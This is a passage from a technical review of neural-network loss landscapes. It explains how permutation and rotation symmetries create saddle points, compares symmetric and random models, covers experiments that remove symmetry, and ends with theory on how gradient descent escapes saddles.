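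The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) cites a stronger theorem by Quynh Nguyen for deep networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. If the network is sufficiently overparameterised, the parameters with loss below any given level form a connected set. This rules out spurious minima that are strictly lower than everything around them, because at a level just above such a minimum, the set would include a separate region around it.

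### From spurious minima to saddles

Even in a much narrower network, a few extra neurons can create a descent direction at spurious minima. Safran and Shamir observed that slight overparameterisation makes such minima far rarer in their ReLU student networks. In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2022) found the mechanism for several families of symmetric minima, again with d perpendicular teacher neurons.

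For the most symmetric family, which is unchanged by all d! joint reorderings of neurons and inputs, one extra neuron is enough. A new eigenvalue appears that for large d is close to

¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075

The negative eigenvalue occurs d − 1 times, and all the other eigenvalues stay positive. For minima in which one neuron differs from the rest, like the six-neuron example in the previous section, adding one neuron only raises the size of the smallest affected teacher from six neurons to eight. Adding two neurons turns the whole family into saddles. These results still hold when small changes to the teacher break its symmetry.

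Adding the neurons hardly changes the loss at these points, and the loss curves downward only slightly, with a curvature of −0.0075. With this curvature, gradient flow needs about 300 units of time to enlarge a small deviation tenfold. Extra width is also not always enough for a student to match its teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues mention hard teachers that even students twice as wide rarely match.

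Thériault and Tantari (2025), in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, prove a related result for a model that stores learned prototypes and classifies an input by its similarity to them. Duplicating some prototypes of a trained model and giving each copy half of the original's weight produces a critical point of the larger model, which is a saddle if a parameter β is large enough.

Each prototype is the centre of a cluster on a sphere, and a large β makes the clusters narrow. The condition therefore resembles the one for Gaussian mixtures, where splitting a component helps if its data are more spread out than the component itself. Thériault and Tantari use the saddles to train a large model with much less computation than training it from the start. They train a small model, duplicate its prototypes and continue training from there.

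### Channels to infinity

When Martinelli and colleagues started gradient flow close to a saddle line, some runs entered a channel, a long valley parallel to that line. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without bound, with opposite signs.

The two neurons don't simply cancel. Let their incoming weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a unit vector, and let their outgoing weights be s and −s with s = c/(2ε). Together they compute

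c·[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)]/(2ε)

As ε shrinks, this approaches the derivative c(Δ·x)σ′(w·x), a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that depends on w·x. Some networks include such gated linear units by design. Here a pair of ordinary neurons approximates one, but would need infinite weights to match it exactly.

Progress along the channel is extremely slow. The loss exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to ε², or equivalently 1/s², so its slope in s is proportional to 1/s³. Under gradient flow, s then grows like the fourth root of time, and each doubling of s takes 16 times as long as the previous one. A run in a channel is easy to mistake for one that has converged to a flat minimum.

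The largest curvature across the channel grows like s². Gradient descent with step size α becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/α, so in practice the algorithm gets stuck near the entrance.

Channels are common in networks with biases, unlike the stable parts of saddle lines. Martinelli and colleagues found that, on every data set they tried, a substantial share of runs from ordinary random starts ended in a channel. This happened more often when the target function was rough. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima. Networks with three hidden layers had channels in every layer, sometimes in several layers at once. In one example with two neurons, the best possible fit lies at the end of a channel.

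The numerical solver never stopped in a channel, and the loss continued to fall when Martinelli and colleagues jumped ahead by repeatedly shrinking ε. There is no general proof that the loss keeps falling to infinity, but if it does, these losses aren't coercive, and the mountain-pass argument applies only with a penalty on the weights. Such a penalty stops the run partway along the channel.

### Deep networks and transformers

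In a deep network, the neurons in each layer can be reordered independently of those in other layers, so the numbers of orderings multiply. One layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits. For 32 such layers, the number of orderings has about 417,000 digits.

The counts of flat pieces also multiply across layers, so adding layers widens the ratio between critical pieces and solution pieces, whichever is more numerous. Suppose that each layer needs ten neurons, and compare the solutions with the copies of one nine-neuron critical point. In a single layer, the ratio of critical pieces to solution pieces is 1.75 with 11 neurons and 0.50 with 13. With three layers, the ratios are 5.4 and 0.13. *Embedding Principle* (2021) adds that in deeper networks the full sets of embedded critical points are generally curved, so the flat pieces are only part of them.

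A transformer layer with H attention heads and n feed-forward neurons has H!·n! reorderings. The layer adds up its heads' outputs, so a head can be copied as a neuron can, by splitting its output matrix between the two copies in the proportions γ and 1 − γ. The same calculation then gives a line of critical points.

Transformers also have continuous symmetries, which Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Within an attention head, a change to one weight matrix can cancel an invertible change to another. In models that use a normalisation called RMSNorm, rotating the vectors that pass between layers leaves the output unchanged if the weights rotate with them. A transformer's solutions therefore form continuous families even if it has no surplus neurons or heads.

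### Straight paths between trained networks

The path that connects two solutions may wind. Two groups of researchers reported in 2018 that curves of low loss also join networks trained separately on real data. Requiring the path to be straight is a stricter test. The barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight segment between them exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the losses at its ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected.

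Separately trained networks usually fail this test at first, according to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026). Symmetry alone could cause this. Blending a network with a copy of itself whose neurons have been reordered usually gives a network that performs badly, though undoing the reordering would remove the barrier completely.

In 2022, researchers conjectured that separately trained networks all lie in one nearly convex region of low loss once their neurons are suitably reordered. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes this conjecture and the experiments that supported it a year later. Finding the best reordering of all layers at once is NP-hard. A common method instead matches one layer at a time, pairing neurons with similar weights while the other layers stay fixed, and repeats until nothing changes.

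The successes depend heavily on width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) notes that ResNet-20, a small image classifier, had to be 32 times as wide as normal before matching produced a straight path. The paper shows that width itself makes linear connectivity much more likely, whereas the usual explanation was that wider networks offer more reorderings. In a wide enough merged network, the two original computations run side by side with little interference, and each layer's output is close to a scaled-down sum of the two originals' outputs. As a result, the merged network behaves like an ensemble of both.

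This weakens the case for the conjecture. Two networks could learn quite different functions and still have a good midpoint if their computations don't interfere. A low barrier in a very wide network is therefore poor evidence that the two solutions are the same up to reordering of their neurons.

Theus and colleagues report that in transformers, barriers often remain after reordering alone. When they also used the continuous symmetries, they found straight paths with low or zero barriers between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 models. One version of their method trains the matching to make the loss on the path small. They got better results from "soft" matchings, which blend several neurons, but these change the network's function slightly, so the networks being compared are no longer exact symmetric copies of the originals.

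In mixture-of-experts models, a layer can contain several small networks called experts, which can be reordered along with the neurons inside them. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) matches the experts first and then their neurons, and finds straight low-loss paths between models. This is probably an easier test than comparing models trained from scratch, because the models are fine-tuned and, in some of the experiments, only the first layer contains experts.

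The transformers in these studies are also small by current standards. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), for example, reports its larger tests on vision transformers and GPT-2 models with 12 layers. It is still unknown whether symmetry accounts for most of the distance between two separately trained frontier models.

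## Saddles that permutation symmetry does not explain

Permutation symmetry explains many of the saddles described so far, but not all. Matrix factorisation has this symmetry, yet its saddles come mostly from the matrix being factorised, and its solutions aren't isolated. Random functions have enormous numbers of saddles and almost no symmetry. We can also test how much symmetry matters by removing it from a neural network and seeing what changes.

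### Matrix factorisation

Let M be a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with distinct positive eigenvalues λ₁ > … > λ₁₀ and unit eigenvectors v₁, …, v₁₀. The task is to approximate M by a matrix of rank at most five, by minimising

f(U) = ‖UUᵀ − M‖²

over all 10 × 5 matrices U. The product UUᵀ is the sum of uₖuₖᵀ over the five columns uₖ, so reordering the columns or flipping their signs changes nothing. This gives 2⁵·5! = 3,840 versions of a solution, as many as for five tensor components.

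These versions aren't isolated, because (UR)(UR)ᵀ = UUᵀ for every orthogonal 5 × 5 matrix R. Rotating two columns into each other by 90 degrees swaps them and flips one sign, and f stays constant throughout. The 3,840 versions therefore lie on two connected sets, with 1,920 on each. The two sets are mirror images, and no gradual rotation connects them.

The gradient of f is 4(UUᵀ − M)U. For it to vanish, M must map the space spanned by the columns of U to itself, and UUᵀ must agree with M on that space. Some set S of eigenvectors then spans the space, which gives

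UUᵀ = Σ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ over i in S

f(U) = Σ λᵢ² over i not in S

Since U has five columns, S contains at most five of the ten eigenvectors. There are 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 + 252 = 638 such sets, and each corresponds to a family of critical points related by rotations and reflections.

Two kinds of change can lower f. If S has fewer than five members, a suitable rotation leaves a column of U empty, and adding a missing eigenvector vⱼ to that column has curvature −4λⱼ. Tilting a column from a used eigenvector vᵢ towards a missing one vⱼ has curvature 4(λᵢ − λⱼ), which is negative if the missing eigenvalue is larger. If S has s members, the index is therefore

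(5 − s)(10 − s) + the number of pairs in which a missing eigenvalue exceeds a used one

For example, if the eigenvalues are 10, 9, …, 1, some of the families are:

| Eigenvalues used | f | Index | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 55 | 0 | Global minima |
| 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 | 66 | 1 | Saddles |
| 10, 9, 8, 7 | 91 | 6 | Saddles |
| 10 | 285 | 36 | Saddles |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 330 | 25 | Saddles |
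| None | 385 | 50 | Local maximum |

Only the family that uses the five largest eigenvalues consists of minima, and only U = 0 is a maximum. The other 636 families consist of strict saddles, which are partial solutions that leave out a component or use a worse one in its place.

The second row of the table is the pass between the two mirror-image sets of minima. The lowest path across turns v₅ into −v₅ by way of v₆, which raises f by λ₅² − λ₆², or 11 in this example. The mountain-pass argument accounts for this family of saddles but not for the other 635.

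*Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2016) attributes the saddles to the rotations. It considers the case where M has the same rank as the approximation, and proves that every point is near a strict saddle, near a global minimum or in a region with a large gradient. The rotations force U = 0 to be a critical point and make the saddles come in continuous families. But the number of families of critical points depends on M. If M has rank five, there are 32 instead of 638. If M is the identity matrix, the families for all sets S of the same size merge into one, leaving six. This extra symmetry in M reduces the number of separate saddle families from 636 to four.

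Another symmetry helps to locate the saddles. In the eigenvector basis, flipping the sign of row j of U leaves f unchanged. The saddles that omit vⱼ have a zero in row j, so they lie in the fixed subspace of that flip. This symmetry comes from the target M and is unrelated to swapping the columns of U.

### Linear networks

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, found the same structure in a linear autoencoder. This network compresses its input x through a narrow hidden layer and is trained to reproduce it. Its output is ABx, where A and B are weight matrices. With ten inputs and five hidden neurons, the critical points again correspond to sets of at most five eigenvectors, now of the data's covariance matrix. At the minimum, the network projects the data onto the five leading eigenvectors, as principal component analysis does. Every other critical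 point is a saddle, including A = B = 0, where a small change to the weights can lower or raise the error depending on the sign of AB.

As in any matrix factorisation, A and B are unique only up to an invertible matrix C, and reordering the hidden neurons is one choice of C. Baldi and Hornik expected training to end at a random-looking C. This would explain why the hidden neurons in earlier simulations contributed equally instead of each representing one principal component.

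In a separate 1988 paper, Baldi noted that lower saddles tend to be harder to escape because they have fewer directions of descent. The table above shows the same tendency, with exceptions. The saddles that use only the eigenvalue 10 are lower than those that use 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but have a higher index.

Later papers extended these results. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) proves the complex version, and *Critical Points of Neural Networks* (2017) describes every critical point of a linear network with one hidden layer. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (2017) treats several matrix problems together, including completing a matrix from some of its entries. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves that linear networks of any depth and width have no spurious minima under squared loss, but those with more than one hidden layer can have saddles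 without negative curvature, like the one in ½(xyz − 1)². Huang and Deng caution that the result doesn't extend to the cross-entropy loss.

A small change to the model can create spurious minima. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) finds them in autoencoders with tied weights, where A is the transpose of B. The smallest case has one hidden neuron with weights (a, b) and a single data point (1, 0). The output is (a², ab), so the squared error is

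(1 − a²)² + a²b²

The solutions are at a = ±1, b = 0. If a = 0, the error is 1 whatever b is, and the curvature in a is 2(b² − 2). These points are local maxima when |b| < √2 and spurious minima when |b| > √2, with saddles only at the boundary, |b| = √2. With a large b, reproducing the first coordinate even partly also puts an unwanted value in the second, which adds more error than the improvement in the first removes. Starting from small weights avoids this.

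### Random functions

Saddles are common in a random high-dimensional function because the function could curve downward in any of many directions. At a minimum in n dimensions, none of the n curvatures can be negative. If each were independently positive or negative with equal probability, all n would be positive with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

For a random symmetric matrix, the probability is far smaller because the eigenvalues repel each other. The 2 × 2 case shows how. If the entries are Gaussian and no direction is special, the eigenvalues are c ± √(p² + q²), where c, p and q are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Both eigenvalues are positive if c exceeds the square root, which means that the point (c, p, q) lies inside a cone. That happens 14.6% of the time, compared with 25% for independent signs. For large n, Dean and Majumdar showed in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of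 Random Matrices* (2006) that the probability is about

exp(−n²·(ln 3)/4)

For n = 100, this is roughly 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, while 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁰.

Random functions can still have minima, since any continuous function on a sphere has at least one. The estimate applies only to critical points at average height. Bray and Dean (2007), in *Statistics of Critical Points of Gaussian Fields on Large-Dimensional Spaces*, worked out how the curvature depends on height. At a critical point of a smooth Gaussian random function, the Hessian behaves like a random symmetric matrix plus a multiple of the identity, and the multiple grows as the point gets lower. About half of the eigenvalues are negative at average height. At lower points the whole spectrum shifts upward, until no negative eigenvalues remain. In high dimensions, the height of a critical point therefore almost determines what fraction of its eigenvalues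 are negative.

### Random and orthogonal tensors compared

The tensor problem allows a direct comparison between symmetry and randomness. Filling T with random Gaussian numbers, instead of building it from perpendicular components, turns the objective −T(u,u,u,u) on the unit sphere into what physicists call a spherical spin glass. The only remaining symmetry is u → −u.

The critical points are the unit vectors u for which T(u,u,u,·) is a multiple of u, known as eigenvectors of the tensor. Cartwright and Sturmfels (2013), in *The Number of Eigenvalues of a Tensor*, proved that a generic symmetric fourth-order tensor in d dimensions has (3ᵈ − 1)/2 of them, counting complex solutions and treating multiples of a vector as one. The orthogonal tensor has exactly this many pairs of real critical points. So the degree of the equations fixes the number 3ᵈ − 1, and the orthogonal tensor is special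 because all its solutions are real and have simple formulas.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2013), in *Random Matrices and Complexity of Spin Glasses*, calculated the expected numbers of real critical points for large random tensors. For fourth-order tensors, their formulas give these leading growth rates:

| | Orthogonal tensor | Random tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Complex eigenvectors, up to scale | (3ᵈ − 1)/2 | (3ᵈ − 1)/2 |
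| Real critical points | 3ᵈ − 1 | about 3^(d/2) |
| Local minima | 2d | about e^(0.049d) |
| Depth of the minima | All equal | Nearly all at least 96.5% of the deepest |

In 1,000 dimensions, the orthogonal tensor has 2,000 minima and the random tensor has about 10²¹, even though it has far fewer critical points overall. Its lowest critical points are minima. Saddles of index one appear slightly higher up, then those of index two, and so on. Above a certain height, nearly all critical points have an index proportional to d.

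Ge and Ma (2017) studied a case between these two in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*. Their tensor is a sum of fourth powers of random vectors, with more vectors than dimensions but far fewer than d². Reordering the vectors leaves the sum unchanged, but in general no symmetry of the objective maps one vector to another. Ge and Ma maximise T(u,u,u,u) and prove that every local maximum with a value at least slightly above that of a typical random direction is close to one of the true components. So the tensor can have good, nearly equivalent optima even without a symmetry that relates them. The guarantee requires a start slightly better than random, because a random start usually falls just outside the region that the theorem covers.

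### The random picture of neural networks

Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) applied the random-function picture to neural networks in *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization*. They trained small networks on reduced versions of two image data sets, then ran Newton's method from points along the training runs to find nearby critical points. Critical points with higher error had a larger fraction of negative eigenvalues, as Bray and Dean's result suggests. They concluded that saddles are a bigger obstacle to training than bad local minima.

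One weakness of this evidence is how the critical points were sampled. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) tests methods for finding critical points on a network whose critical points are known from theory. All the methods find critical points, but they need strict cutoffs to be accurate, and they all return biased samples.

A second weakness is that index and height are also linked in functions that aren't random. In the orthogonal tensor problem, a critical point with p nonzero coordinates has index p − 1 and value −1/p, so the index always rises with height. The pattern is similar but looser in matrix factorisation. Dauphin and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that high critical points have many descent directions, but not that network losses resemble random functions.

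Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) made the analogy explicit in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*. They wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path whose neurons are all active contributes its input times the product of its weights. Under several assumptions, the loss becomes the energy of a spherical spin glass whose order is the number of weight layers. The model predicts that local minima lie in a narrow band near the global minimum, as in the table above. In their experiments on small images of digits, the final losses did vary less as the networks got wider.

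The assumptions are hard to defend. The model treats the inputs on different paths as independent, though every path starts from the same few input values. It also treats a path's activity as independent of the inputs and weights that determine it. Huang and Deng say such assumptions remain unverified for practical architectures. Kawaguchi needed no such assumption for linear networks but used an independence assumption from this line of work for nonlinear ones.

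The spin-glass model lacks the permutation symmetry of a neural network. A critical point with ten distinct neurons in a hidden layer is one of 10! critical points with exactly the same loss. A spin glass with independent random coefficients has no such copies, apart from those that sign changes produce. The model may still be a rough guide to how index varies with height, but it can't describe how solutions and saddles are arranged.

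### What would distinguish the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions:

| | Interchangeable parts | Rotations | Random function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical points at exactly the same height | Separate reordered copies | Continuous families | None, apart from sign changes |
| Hessian at a saddle | Repeated eigenvalues where parts coincide or balance | Zero eigenvalues along the family | All eigenvalues different |
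| Location of saddles | Often where parts coincide or balance | At sets of eigenvectors, in matrix factorisation | No special location |
| Main source of additional saddles | More parts | More distinct eigenvalues in the target | More dimensions |

Repeated eigenvalues are the sharpest test for symmetry, because a random symmetric matrix has zero probability of any exact repeat. At a critical point of the orthogonal tensor with ten dimensions and seven nonzero coordinates, the eigenvalue −8/7 occurs six times and 4/7 occurs three times. In the 16-weight network that Liu analysed, one negative eigenvalue occurs nine times and another occurs three times, so it also passes this test.

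Large trained networks don't match the random picture closely either. Huang and Deng report that the Hessians of these networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and a broad mass near zero. Extra neurons produce many zero eigenvalues, but other kinds of redundancy do too, so this pattern alone doesn't show which symmetry is responsible.

### Removing symmetry with a small push

Removing a symmetry needn't remove the saddles it created. In the two-number problem from the first section, adding 0.01(a − b) to the objective breaks the swap symmetry. The two minima now differ in height by about 0.04, but the saddle remains and only moves from (0, 0) to about (0.005, −0.005). This small asymmetry barely changes the landscape, but runs that start exactly on the fixed subspace, the line a = b, no longer stay on it.

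Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, do this for whole networks. Ordinary weight decay pulls all parameters towards zero, which often favours symmetric points because they have smaller weights. Their method, syre, instead pulls the parameters towards a fixed random point near zero. They prove that if the loss has only countably many swap or reflection symmetries, this removes all of them with probability 1 under mild conditions.

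One test of syre used a network that started with some of its hidden neurons identical. Ordinary training got stuck, and the final loss was worse when more neurons were identical. With syre, the starting point no longer affected the result. But for the image classifier ResNet18, small random shifts made no significant difference to accuracy. This suggests that exactly symmetric points are not a serious obstacle when training starts from random weights.

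The method helped more where training tends to collapse onto symmetric points. In one experiment, a simple classifier used features that a network had learned from unlabelled images. Syre raised accuracy from 22.2% to about 32% with features from the last layer, while features from the layer before it gave about 46% with or without syre. The method therefore closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the layers, although Ziyin and colleagues put the share at about half. They attribute this collapse to a rotation symmetry of the last weight matrix, so it isn't evidence about reordering neurons.

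### Removing symmetry by fixing weights

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, made larger changes in two network designs. In one, a different subset of each neuron's incoming weights stays fixed at random values, so exchanging two neurons changes the network. In the other, a fixed random matrix mixes the neurons inside the activation function. Networks of the same design share these fixed values but start from different trainable weights.

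They first measured the barrier halfway along the straight line between two separately trained networks:

| Network | Standard | Standard, neurons matched | Mixed activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, small photographs | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, eight times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
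| Graph network, research papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Fixing weights lowered the barrier more than matching the neurons of standard networks did. This may be because the matching algorithm doesn't find the best reordering, or because fixing weights does more than break the permutation symmetry.

Lim and colleagues also measured the loss along the line from each network's initial weights to its trained weights, using 300 ResNets of each type. The loss fell all the way for 26% of the standard networks, 87% of those with the mixed activation and 100% of those with fixed weights. On these measures, the landscape without symmetry looks much closer to convex.

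Yet standard ResNets needed 11 passes through the data on average to reach 70% training accuracy, while the most asymmetric ones needed up to 72. In a larger collection of 10,000 networks of each type, average test accuracy was 73.8% for standard ResNets and 64.0% for those with fixed weights. So a smoother straight-line path doesn't mean faster or better training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, though, because the fixed weights were often about 30 times as large as typical starting weights and left fewer weights to train.

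The results were better for Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights. A common method fits a single Gaussian, which can't cover all the reordered copies of a solution. After 50 passes through the data, a 16-layer fully connected network reached 13.5% accuracy on ten classes of photographs, barely above chance, while the version with fixed weights reached 55.2%. ResNets gained at most about two percentage points, and a 20-layer ResNet gained nothing on the same photographs. The fully connected network's large gain may have another cause, since large fixed weights could also help signals get through 16 layers.

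### Symmetries that remain in practice

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing the exact permutation symmetry separately from the effect of the fixed weights' size. Setting the fixed weights to zero removes the symmetry because each neuron then has a different set of usable inputs. But the barriers between separately trained networks stayed high, and reordering the neurons lowered them about as well as in standard networks. The networks connected without reordering only when the fixed weights were large.

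Neurons with different inputs can still perform the same function. If a neuron does not receive one pixel of an image, that pixel's value can often be estimated from neighbouring pixels. Two neurons are then almost interchangeable on the data, even though swapping them would change the network's output for inputs outside the data.

Bürgin and colleagues showed this in a small experiment. They copied each of two random numbers into t of a network's 20 inputs and let each neuron use any given input with probability 15%. With t = 1, a neuron has a 15% chance of receiving a given number, so neurons differ in which functions they can compute. With t = 10, the chance is 80%, and most neurons can compute the same functions. Separately trained networks connected well for t = 1 but had a high barrier between them for t = 10.

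Large fixed weights can fail in the same way if the data vary in only a few directions. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on data with k independent directions of variation. On such data, the difference between the fixed parts of the two most similar neurons scales roughly as √k·64^(−2/k):

| Directions k | √k·64^(−2/k) | Accuracy lost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
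| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

Each accuracy figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend is large and in the predicted direction. It also favours symmetry over randomness as an explanation for these barriers. If the barriers came from a generic random landscape, we would not expect reordering the neurons of a network with no exact permutation symmetry to help.

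Bürgin and colleagues also explain why removing symmetry can make learning worse. Larger fixed weights make each neuron take on the same role more reliably across runs, but they also limit how much training can change what the neuron computes. In the extreme case, the network is close to one with random, untrained hidden neurons, which can't approximate some functions well.

Even so, networks with fixed weights don't all learn the same function. Chernov and Novitskij (2025), in *The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles*, averaged the outputs of up to 64 separately trained networks on five data sets. Networks with fixed weights gained more from averaging than standard networks did, and the gain increased with the size of the ensemble. Averaging helps only if the networks make different errors, and reordering neurons doesn't change the outputs. So training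 doesn't always find the same solution, even though the barriers between networks with fixed weights are low. Consistent with this, Lim and colleagues found that the weights of asymmetric ResNets ended up about 1.5 times as far apart as those of standard ones, and the weights of asymmetric graph networks only slightly closer together.

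## How gradient-based training passes saddles or stalls at them

A loss can have very many saddles and still be easy to minimise. The loss for finding one of ten tensor components has 58,004 saddles, but they share only eight loss values, and a descending run can pass close to at most one saddle at each value. The length of the run depends on how close it comes to those few saddles and how steeply the loss falls away from them.

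### How long an escape takes

Suppose that the Hessian at a strict saddle has an eigenvalue −γ, and that a run is a small distance δ from the saddle along the corresponding eigenvector. The slope of the loss there is about −γδ, so a gradient descent step with step size η increases δ to (1 + ηγ)δ. Starting from δ₀, the displacement reaches 1 after about

ln(1/δ₀)/(ηγ)

steps. For η = 0.01, this gives:

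| Starting displacement δ₀ | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 0.001 | 690 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,400 | 14,000 | 140,000 |

Starting at a displacement of 0.000001 instead of 0.001 only doubles the escape time, whereas reducing the curvature tenfold makes it ten times as long. The length of the specialisation plateau in student networks follows the same formula, with a starting displacement of about 1/√N.

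Exponential growth also makes plateaus end suddenly. With γ = 1 and δ₀ = 0.000001, the displacement takes about 1,150 steps to reach 0.1, and by then the loss has fallen by only 0.005. Over the next 230 steps, it falls by about 0.5.

### Why identical neurons never separate

The formula gives no finite value if δ₀ is exactly zero, as it is when two neurons start with the same weights. On given data, a neuron's gradient depends only on its own weights and the network's errors, so the two neurons take the same step and stay identical. If all 1,000 neurons in a layer start with the same weights, training can never make the layer do more than a single neuron could.

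Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, doesn't separate two neurons with identical weights, because the choice of batch adds the same noise to both neurons' gradients. Adam doesn't separate them either, because it gives the same step to two weights with the same history of gradients. Separating them takes random starting weights or noise that is independent for each weight.

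*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that the same holds for convolutional kernels and attention heads. It also identifies other relationships that gradient flow preserves. A unit whose weights are all zero keeps them at zero, provided that zero weights make its output zero for every input. If all the weights of one ReLU neuron are the same positive multiple of another's, they remain so. In a linear network, any linear dependence between neurons persists. Each such relationship makes the network behave as if it had one unit fewer.

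### Guarantees with and without noise

Lee and colleagues proved that random starting weights are enough for gradient descent to avoid strict saddles in the long run. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) restates the theorem with its assumptions. The Hessian must be continuous, the gradient must change at a rate of at most some constant ℓ, and the step size must be below 1/ℓ. If gradient descent then converges, with probability 1 its limit has no negative curvature. The starting points that lead to a strict saddle have probability zero, like the line a = b in the two-number problem.

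This theorem gives no bound on the number of steps. It also allows convergence to flat saddles, since they have no negative curvature.

Ge and colleagues obtained a bound by adding a random vector of length 1 to the gradient at every step. They assume that the loss is bounded, that its gradient and Hessian change at limited rates, and that the error in each gradient estimate is bounded. They also assume the condition from the tensor problem, that every point has a sizeable gradient, has sizeable negative curvature or lies near a minimum with positive curvature in all directions. Their proof treats these three cases separately:

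- If the gradient is at least of order √η, one step lowers the loss by an average of order η².
- If the gradient is smaller but there is negative curvature, the noise pushes the run slightly in the downhill direction and the gradient then amplifies this push. Within a number of steps of order 1/η, the loss falls by an average of order η.
- If the run is close to a minimum, it very probably stays there for the rest of the allotted time.

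In the first two cases, the loss falls by at least about η² per step on average. Since the loss is bounded, this can last at most about 1/η² steps, so the run must reach a minimum by then. It ends up within about √η of the minimum, apart from logarithmic factors. Getting ten times closer therefore requires a step size 100 times smaller and about 10,000 times as many steps. The constants grow polynomially with the number of parameters d.

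Ge and colleagues note that adding noise is unnecessary if the gradient estimates already vary in every direction. The estimates don't when two neurons are identical, because both neurons get the same gradient whichever batch is chosen.

A later method, perturbed gradient descent, adds noise only occasionally. When the gradient is small and there has been no recent perturbation, it moves the parameters to a random point in a small ball around their current position, then continues with ordinary gradient descent. Du and colleagues quote a bound for reaching a point where the gradient is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes. If the absolute value of the loss is at most B and the allowed probability of failure is q, the number of steps is at most a constant times

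(ℓB/ε²)·log⁴(dℓB/(ε²q))

The number of parameters d appears only inside the logarithm. If ℓB/(ε²q) is a million and ℓ, B and ρ don't change, going from a thousand parameters to a billion multiplies the bound by about 7.7. The escape formula suggests why the dependence is so weak. A random push of length r in d dimensions typically moves the run by about r/√d in the escape direction, which adds only ½ ln d to ln(1/δ₀).

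All these results guarantee at most convergence to a local minimum. In Gaussian mixtures with three or more clusters, a method can avoid every strict saddle and still end at a bad local optimum.

### A chain of saddles

Without added noise, gradient descent can be exponentially slow even from a random start. Du and colleagues prove this with a function of d variables on which every run must pass d saddles in a fixed order. At the first saddle, the function has curvature −γ along x₁, the escape direction, and positive curvature L along all the other variables. Once x₁ is large enough, the run enters the region of the second saddle, where x₂ becomes the escape direction, and so on.

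While the run is near the first saddle, x₂ shrinks, so the run arrives very close to the second saddle. If leaving the first saddle took t steps, x₂ has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−ηLt), and growing back takes another (L/γ)·t steps. x₃ has been shrinking for even longer. The total time therefore grows by a factor of at least 1 + L/γ with each saddle.

Suppose that γ = 1, L = e ≈ 2.72 and every variable starts at 0.1. If we ignore the time between saddles, gradient flow spends about 2.3 units of time at the first saddle, 8.6 at the second, 32 at the third and 118 at the fourth. Leaving the tenth takes about 136,000 times as long as leaving the first. If noise restored each variable to at least 0.01, leaving any saddle would take at most about 4.6 units.

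Du and colleagues join the regions smoothly and mirror the function in every variable, which creates 2ᵈ equivalent minima. The exponential delay then applies to every starting point in a cube around the origin, while perturbed gradient descent needs only polynomial time. In their simulations with five and ten variables, gradient descent plateaued at successive saddles, and each plateau was longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor. The plateaus of perturbed gradient descent were all about the same length.

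This compounding does not occur in the tensor problem, because the gaps between nearly tied coordinates all grow at the same time. In Du and colleagues' function, by contrast, each saddle's escape direction has positive curvature at all the earlier saddles.

In this example the minima lie outside the region where runs start. Du and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can be as slow when the minima lie inside that region. They also expect SGD to be exponentially slow in the worst case, unless its noise acts in every direction. In *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, Zuo (2020) argues that exponential delays can occur even with two variables.

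### Saddles without negative curvature

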